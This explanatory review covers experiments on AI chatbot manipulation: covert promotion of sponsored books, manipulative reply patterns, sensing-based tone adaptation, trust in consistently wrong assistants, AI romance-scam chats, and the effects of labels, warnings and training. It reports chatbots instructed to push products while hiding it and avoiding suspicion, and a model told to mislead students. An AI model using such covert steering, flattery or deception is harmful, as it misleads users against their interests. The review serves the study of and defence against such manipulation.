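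- **Search:** an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasive chatbot:** a chatbot that wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book and never reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled chatbot:** a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
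- **Subtle chatbot:** a persuasive chatbot with further instructions to avoid raising suspicion.

The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models. After choosing a book, people said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

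| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

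Because sponsorship was random, about 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book without any promotion. With the search page, 22.4 percent chose one, which is not clearly different. With the persuasive chatbot, 61.2 percent did, which is 41.2 points above the 20 percent baseline. The persuasive chatbot therefore diverted about half of the 80 percent who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book (41.2 / 80). The subtle chatbot diverted about a quarter.

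Conversation alone made little difference. The neutral chatbot sold sponsored books only 4.4 percentage points more often than the search page, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The generated sales pitch is what raised sales. But the experiment didn't include a pitch that people had written in advance, so it doesn't show that a generated pitch sells more books than a good template.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are not enough. But their confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels might still help noticeably. They also tested the labelled chatbot two weeks after the unlabelled one, on newly recruited people, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

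Even when adverts were labelled, only 39.9 percent of participants said they had noticed bias. The researchers suggest that some people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's enthusiastic tone. Others may have thought that a labelled advert isn't biased, so the wording of a question can lower the count as well as raise it.

Concealing the sales pitch made it less effective but harder to notice. Users chose the promoted products 20.5 points less often with the subtle chatbot than with the persuasive one. The share who reported bias in the subtle chatbot was close to the share for the neutral chatbot, which had no sales pitch.

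The chatbots' tactics help explain why so few people noticed. The persuasive chatbot used superlatives or emotional language about nearly every sponsored book and rarely about the others, which it described more flatly and with more caveats. Shoppers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats only to the rival books than when it treated all the books alike. When it described only the rivals flatly, they were 19 points more likely to do so. These are correlations, because the model chose its own tactics in each conversation. But they suggest that much of the influence came from what the chatbot left out, and a shopper who hasn't read a book can't easily tell that its description is unfairly dull.

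### Why an earlier experiment found more noticing

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier and simpler test in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. They had 528 people in Britain talk to GPT-4 for up to ten minutes about two Haruki Murakami novels and then say which they would buy. The model steered some people towards *Norwegian Wood* and the rest towards *Kafka on the Shore*. Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choices of about 36 percent of people.

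In this experiment, 61 percent of participants recognised the steering, but the design made it easier to notice. The instructions had already explained that the chatbot acted for an imaginary seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and favouritism was easier to spot with only two books to compare. The researchers then asked directly whether the chatbot had tried to influence the choice towards a particular book, and offered £2 for correct answers. The correct answer was always "yes" because the chatbot steered everyone.

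Without an unsteered group, nobody can calculate how many of those answers were false reports, but the follow-up question gives some idea. Of the people who said yes, 96 percent named the right book. Guessers would have been right half the time, so only about 7 percent of the yes answers look like guesses. However, people could have worked out which way they were steered by thinking back over the chat after being asked, so the 61 percent may include people who didn't notice the steering when they chose.

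The 2026 experiments allow a rough correction, because the neutral chatbot made no sales pitch. If its 10.7 percent is the rate of false reports, the formula gives (22.3 − 10.7) / (100 − 10.7), or 13 percent, for the persuasive chatbot and 4 percent for the subtle one. This correction is slightly too strict, because the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first and a few people may have noticed.

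### Manipulation that looks like ordinary help

Neither shopping experiment tested which tactics people recognised. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users about 11 manipulative patterns. They based each pattern on a real incident and, for each one, wrote a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same request. Participants saw both replies, without knowing that one was manipulative, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. The table shows the patterns that people recognised most and least often.

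| Pattern | What the chatbot did | Recognised by |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexual | 31 of 34 |
| Brand favouritism | Added product links to advice on bedroom lighting | 31 of 34 |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Padding | Gave a long answer about a simple coding error | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | Guessed that the user had a very high IQ | 17 of 34 |
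| Undisclosed sources | Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 of 34 |

Participants readily spotted a broken rule or a sales pitch but often missed behaviour that resembled good service, taking padding for thoroughness and flattery for politeness. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping medication. One participant called the reply "heart-warming" and felt deceived only after comparing it with the neutral version. Others looked only for the answer to the user's question and ignored how the chatbot delivered it. A participant who knew little about AI said she would have believed the chatbot's flattering IQ estimate.

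People may also expect manipulation to be obvious. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in Britain about techniques people use to influence each other in conversation. Participants saw persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless, and manipulative or coercive ones as overt and harmful. Someone with those expectations would catch a fake counsellor but might not suspect that a friendly compliment was meant to steer them.

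The interviews probably overstate how often people would notice these patterns in daily life. Participants were asked about manipulation 11 times and always had a neutral reply for comparison, which a real user never sees. Nearly all were in their twenties, and all had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. The overall recognition rate is also unclear, because the paper reports both 310 of 374 cases (83 percent) and an average of 7.5 patterns out of 11 (68 percent). The interviewer explained any pattern a participant missed, so the higher figure may include people who recognised it only after the explanation.

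Participants disagreed about who was to blame. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For an answer with apparently invented references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six people thought users were responsible for falling for flattery. Some felt a company's disclaimer made it unclear how responsible the company was, and a few could not say who was at fault.

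These answers are relevant to whether people see whose interest a system serves. A user who attributes flattery to the model's nature has recognised the tactic but may not ask whether the company gains from it. That explanation can be correct, since training can produce unintended flattery.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Some forms of steering leave nothing in the text for a user to recognise. *Sensed but Not Told* describes an experiment in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of them, the model also received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the data. Participants learned about this only halfway through the experiment.

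Before disclosure, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. After disclosure, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Over the whole session, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 adaptive conversations and 12 of 46 ordinary ones, but disclosure had no clear effect on these opinion shifts.

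Learning about the sensing may therefore have changed what people thought of the chatbot without reducing its influence. The evidence is weak because participants always learned about it halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the lower ratings. An experiment with 24 people could also easily miss a change in influence.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. The adaptive version had extra instructions as well as the signals, and it asked fewer questions, so people may have responded to its more assertive style. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and the instructions, in 15 percent with the instructions alone, and in 3 percent with the signals alone.

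The researchers didn't count how many people suspected the sensing before hearing about it. One participant who knew about it said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." He knew from the disclosure what data the system used, but this didn't help him recognise the tactic.

### Noticing without resisting

In the 2024 shopping experiment, the chatbot influenced even the people who recognised its steering. The effect seemed larger among those who didn't, but that difference was uncertain (p = 0.09). Werner and colleagues asked about steering only after people had chosen, so anyone who recognised it only when asked had no chance to resist it. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show whether people can resist steering they notice as it happens.

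*Annie, Are You Okay?* reports similar results from an experiment on stock-ranking advice. People who received advice that used their personal context rated it 1.46 standard deviations more tailored than others rated theirs, so they clearly noticed the tailoring. Their rankings still moved towards the AI's, and they didn't think less of the AI for it. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable moved less, even though they trusted the AI's morals more. This suggests that knowing the subject protects people better than distrusting the adviser.

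Comparing people who noticed the steering with people who didn't can understate or exaggerate the benefit of noticing. A heavy-handed pitch may be both more persuasive and easier to notice, which would hide any benefit. People who reject a pitch may also examine it more closely and so notice more, which would exaggerate the benefit. Generated phone adverts appeared to be less persuasive when readers identified them as generated, but that comparison has a similar weakness.

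Experiments that randomly assign warnings avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. Labels had no clear effect on book choices, and the warning methods in *AI Watchdog* (2026) did not make people report more awareness of manipulation. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. About 79 percent of those people remembered the disclosure afterwards.

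The book experiments also included a much fuller disclosure. At the end, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the whole experiment, including which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. Of about 152 people who had kept a book after using the persuasive chatbot, 26 now took the dollar, while five people switched the other way. With the search page, 10 of about 133 gave up their book. Among people who had seen the labels, 23 of about 155 reversed their decisions, nearly the same rate as among those who hadn't, so people seem to have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

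Salvi and colleagues see the books that people kept as a sign of real conviction, but the stakes were low. Even before the explanation, more than 60 percent of people in every group preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Many may not have cared much which book they chose, which would have made them easy to steer.

Keeping the book could also be sensible. Someone who learns that a recommendation was biased still doesn't know which other book would have been better, especially if the chatbot described the alternatives too. A person can also recognise a sales technique and still think the product is good. In Yeo and colleagues' interviews, readers dismissed a suspicious statistic but still accepted the argument it supported, which is reasonable only if the argument has other support.

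People can also resist without identifying any tactic. Thomas Costello and colleagues built the chatbot DebunkBot to argue people out of conspiracy theories. It changed many people's beliefs, but Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* how others resisted. Some called it naive, with one complaining, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Others said that liberals program all chatbots, or refused to argue with a computer.

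Most of these objections are about the chatbot itself rather than its methods. Wardle and colleagues found that DebunkBot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, such as affirming what people said and summarising it back to them, but none of the objections they quote mentions this. The transcripts can't show whether suspicion made people resist or whether people determined to keep their beliefs looked for reasons to distrust the chatbot. Either way, this kind of resistance can lead people to reject accurate information as readily as a trick.

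Whether users notice may also depend on whether the chatbot disagrees with them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) analysed conversations about spending and found that people tended to go along with chatbots that shared their values and resist those that didn't, sometimes by exaggerating their original preference. If disagreement is what makes people suspicious, they will be least on guard with a system that begins by agreeing with them, as the neutral but agreeable chatbot did in Sun and Wang's experiment.

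## How much trust is warranted, and what labels and training change

People may do what a system suggests even if they notice that it is steering them or distrust the sender, so distrust doesn't reliably protect them. For example, a walker who distrusts a shoe company may still buy new trainers after a message in its app prompts her to look at her soles, because she can see they have worn smooth. Someone who trusts the app completely may buy trainers she doesn't need because she can't check the app's claims about her knees.

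Trust can be a weak guide to behaviour. In *AI Watchdog*, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a chatbot's manipulative suggestions, but the correlation was only 0.22, or about 5 percent of the variation. The researchers measured trust after the chats, so following the suggestions may also have affected it.

To test whether trust is warranted, researchers can compare what people do with good and bad advice:

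discrimination = share who follow right advice − share who follow wrong advice

The score is the share of people who follow right advice minus the share who follow wrong advice. If 80 percent follow right advice and 20 percent follow wrong advice, the score is 60 points. People who follow all advice or ignore all of it score zero. A warning that lowers both shares by the same number of points makes people more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

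### Warmth and apparent competence

Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people trust chatbots mainly because they are fluent, seem human, reply promptly and consistently, and are easy to use. None of these qualities shows that a chatbot deserves trust. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose goals are set by its operator. Their paper presents no new data.

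*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this view in more than 2,000 interactions. The researchers had 115 people, mostly students, question a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy: recognising what the user feels (cognitive) and appearing to share the feeling (affective). Each quality had three levels, and each person experienced all nine combinations of the two qualities varied for their group. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose from the lowest level of each quality to the highest.

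| Quality | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | 3.02 | No clear effect |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.49 |

The chatbot's competence raised trust almost four times as much as its warmth did. Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem human, and going from medium to maximum warmth added almost no trust. Friendliness therefore did little to make up for apparent incompetence.

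But the researchers varied competence by changing the model's instructions, rather than basing it on how many of its answers were right. Their definition of competence also included coherence, which is close to fluency. The results show that people trust a chatbot that seems capable, which fits Gulati and Oliver's view of fluency, but the results can't show whether people would have trusted an equally polished chatbot whose answers were wrong.

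### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly varied a language model's accuracy. In the first two experiments, 251 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with the model. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, which was wrong about half the time.

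Students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each discussion, while those in the second received no feedback. The table shows how often they adopted the model's answer in the fifth discussion.

| Model's record in the first four discussions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

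These figures are high partly because the student felt unsure about the fifth question. In the first experiment, about 40 percent would have switched by chance. With feedback, students relied less on a model that had been wrong, but still more than its record justified. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can do the opposite of what it recommends.

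Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference in the fifth discussion. Students had some sense of the errors, rating the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 out of 7), but they didn't act on it. All of them had also read a general warning that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

Even with feedback, students couldn't tell why the always-wrong model kept failing. They rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate deception (5.9) almost equally as explanations, although the researchers had told the model to mislead students. The difference matters because better information could correct an honest adviser but not one that serves someone else's interests.

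The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and on that question the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67 percent of students gave up their right answer if the model had always been right before, compared with 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who have good reason to trust a system can therefore still be misled when it makes a mistake.

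Some students received only a hint naming an answer, and 17 percent of them adopted it on the final question, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. This comparison is the closest the experiments come to testing fluency, although a conversation adds reasons as well as polished language.

Those reasons sometimes helped people judge the advice. In the first four discussions without feedback, when the model disagreed with them, students accepted 81 percent of its right answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones, a discrimination score of 33 points. With bare hints, they accepted 25 percent of the right answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, a score of −7. A persuasive explanation can therefore help people recognize a bad answer as well as mislead them into accepting it, at least on questions where they feel confident.

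### A more persuasive adviser can be less helpful

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, most of whom knew no more about the questions than the people they advised. Everyone received feedback. Across all discussions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

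On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, 78 percent of participants followed the AI when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 65 and 33 percent. The discrimination score, which is the difference between the two rates, is 15 points for the AI and 32 for human advisers.

Advisers were right about half the time on this question, so we can calculate how many people ended up with the right answer:

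- after talking to the AI: (78 + 37) / 2, or about 58 percent
- after talking to a person: (65 + 67) / 2, or 66 percent

The figures 37 and 67 are the percentages of participants who rejected wrong advice. Participants' accuracy started at about 50 percent, so the less persuasive advisers seem to have improved it more. The difference in how well participants told right advice from wrong could be due to chance. In ordinary use, GPT-5 would be right on such questions far more than half the time, so following its advice would usually lead to the right answer.

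Together, the four experiments suggest that people can learn how reliable a system is if they promptly find out when it is wrong. Much advice doesn't come with such feedback. Someone who follows an app's tips for protecting her knees may wait years to see how her knees hold up, and she will never know how they would have fared without the tips.

### Trusting a machine more than a person

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals build an online friendship or romance before asking for money. In their experiment, 22 people exchanged messages for seven days with two partners, one of them a language model, and believed that both were human.

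Participants rated the model higher than the human on overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). Its advantage on reliability was less certain (p = 0.076). The clearest gains were therefore in how close people felt to their partner rather than how dependable they thought it was. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, ten people (46 percent) did so for the model and four (18 percent) for the human.

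After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, as people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. But guessing would have been right only about half the time, so there must have been real clues, even if hindsight made them seem more obvious. Some participants had briefly suspected the model during the week, but nearly all of them had decided it was human, which suggests that being able to spot a machine doesn't help much unless something prompts people to use that ability.

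The experiment was small, and most participants came from a university community. The two partners recommended different apps, which may have affected how many people installed them. The participants had agreed to chat every day, and the human partners weren't professional scammers. Installing an app also carries much less risk than sending money, so the 46 percent isn't an estimate of how many people would fall for a real scam.

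### Recovering after manipulation

Little is known about how trust changes after people have been manipulated. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people 12 tasks with neutral or manipulative AI responses, then checked for lasting effects 24 hours and a week later. The manipulative responses appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or altruism.

On the researchers' persistence index, which runs from 0 to 1, appeals to authority scored 0.61 after a week and neutral responses scored 0.32. On a second index, people who had three or more manipulative interactions recovered 28 percent more slowly. These results suggest that manipulation can have lasting effects, but there are good reasons to doubt the numbers.

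The researchers devised the indices themselves and don't report trust separately over time. Their index of vulnerability is:

vulnerability = a₁C + a₂(1 − T) + a₃E

C stands for compliance, E for emotional reaction, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the weights. T stands for "trust calibration", defined as the change in a person's trust in AI. Taken literally, this definition means that someone who became warier after a manipulative message would count as more vulnerable than someone who became more trusting.

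Each participant saw both neutral and manipulative responses, so it's hard to attribute a change a week later to one kind of message. The paper also gives two different values, 0.71 and 0.90, for the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and vulnerability. With these problems and only 120 participants, the study doesn't reliably estimate how quickly trust recovers.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students began to lose trust in a model that was always wrong. When it disagreed with them, 56 percent adopted its answer in the first discussion and 35 percent in the fourth. The share rose to 61 percent in the fifth, probably because students felt unsure about that question. People may therefore remain vulnerable to an unreliable system on the questions where they most want advice.

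### What an AI label changes

The simplest proposed remedy is to tell people that an AI wrote the message. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read an argument against their own view, such as a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some readers that it came from AI and others that it came from people.

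Readers were more receptive to the argument when they thought it came from AI. They were also more willing to share it and look for more information, and felt less hostile towards the other side. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The summary gives no effect sizes and doesn't report whether anyone's opinion changed.

Labels had the opposite effect on advertising. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a field study by researchers at New York University and Emory University, who ran image ads on Google's advertising network. Unlabelled ads made entirely by AI received 19 percent more clicks per view than human-made ads. Ads that disclosed the use of AI received about 31.5 percent fewer clicks per view than unlabelled human-made ads. If the labelled ads were also made entirely by AI, disclosure cut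 their click rate by 42 percent (1 − 0.685/1.19).

Both results can be true because the label affects a different worry in each case. Someone reading a political argument from the other side may suspect the author of bias, so crediting it to AI removes a reason to dismiss it. But people know that ads are meant to sell something, whoever made them, and an AI label may make them wonder whether the picture shows the real product. The outcomes also differ, since clicking on an ad is a step towards buying and so involves more commitment than hearing out an argument.

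Neither study shows whether labels change persuasion itself. The 2025 experiment *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* tested this directly, with the result given in its title. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites it and a study of biased AI writing assistants as evidence that labels don't reliably reduce AI's influence. The experiment with GPT-5 also suggests this. By the end, 94 percent of the people who had talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI, yet it had persuaded people more often than the human advisers had.

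Authorship labels can't do much to improve people's judgment, because accurate and inaccurate AI messages carry the same label. Disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade seems more promising, since it reduced persuasion in an experiment described earlier, although "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on book choices. Authorship labels are more useful against impersonation. In the scam experiment, most people identified the AI once they were told that one partner was an AI.

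### Warnings during a conversation

*AI Watchdog* describes a tool that monitors a conversation and warns the user about suspicious replies. In its experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In 10 of its 28 turns, the chatbot used a manipulative technique, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. A separate language model checked every turn. The table shows how often people followed the manipulative suggestions.

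| Help that people received | Followed the suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warnings that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings were clearly better than no help. For example, 13 percent of people with these warnings chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative, compared with 50 percent of people without help. The groups, with 30 people each, were too small to show whether the dismissable warnings were better than the other kinds of help.

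None of the warnings made people more aware of manipulation, so the dismissable ones may just have made them more cautious, perhaps about good advice too.

The tool made enough mistakes for this to be a concern. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed on average 1.3 of the 10 manipulative turns and gave about four warnings during the other 18, where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Those four were nearly a third of its warnings, and most were probably false alarms, because human checkers found manipulation in only about 2 percent of such turns.

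False alarms would make up a larger share of warnings if manipulation were less common. If 5 in every 100 replies were manipulative and the tool's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about four of the five and raise about 21 false alarms, so more than 80 percent of its warnings would be wrong.

The tasks included both ordinary and manipulated choices, but the researchers measured compliance only for the manipulated ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the warnings also made people less likely to follow honest advice. The researchers point out that a monitoring tool could steer people too, and could learn which users are easiest to influence.

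### Training people beforehand

Fan and colleagues tried teaching people how language models work. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants played the part of a model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that people would rate highly. The tutorial also included examples of persuasion and manipulation. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

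All 274 participants then interacted with one of three AI agents: one that raised money for Save the Children, one that asked for money without naming a cause, or one that recommended hotels. The tutorial reduced persuasion across the three agents, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). In the comparison group, 32.4 percent gave money to the agent that named no cause. At that odds ratio, the share would fall to about 22 percent with the tutorial.

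But persuasion was also less successful in the charity and hotel cases, which Fan and colleagues had classed as ethical. They acknowledge that the tutorial may make people resist worthwhile appeals too. Some results do suggest better judgment. Among people who gave anything, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 versus $63) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 versus $61). However, this comparison leaves out everyone who refused to give, and no real money was involved.

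The tutorial reduced persuasion, but neither trust in AI nor self-reported knowledge of AI explained why. Trust fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 after both the tutorial and the video, with no significant difference between them. Participants met the agents in the same session as the tutorial, so the tutorial's effect on persuasion may fade.

Researchers could use Jones and colleagues' design to test whether training or warnings make people reject honest advice. They would give trained and untrained people an assistant that is right half the time, without feedback, and compare their discrimination scores. They could test live warnings the same way. A remedy that cut acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points and right answers by 5 would improve people's judgment, while one that cut both by 20 would only make them less willing to accept advice.

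### Questions to ask before relying on a system

A user should ask:

- What would I have done without this advice? Writing down an answer before the chat makes it easier to see what changed.
- How soon would I find out that the advice was wrong? If it would take years, important claims need checking elsewhere first.
- Which claims can I verify, and which am I accepting because the system sounds capable or kind?
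- Who gains if I follow the advice?

A company or public body that deploys such a system should ask:

- How often do users follow the system when it is right, and how often when it is wrong?
- Can we promptly tell users how earlier advice turned out?
- If we make the system warmer, will users trust it more without its becoming more accurate?
- Do our warnings stop people from following good advice?

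A regulator should ask:

- Should a label disclose that an AI wrote the message, that the message is meant to persuade, or who is paying for it?
- Has anyone tested the proposed label or warning on people's decisions, with both good and bad advice?
- Can independent auditors see the system's instructions and check its advice against known answers?
- Who operates the monitoring tool, and what happens to the conversations it reads?
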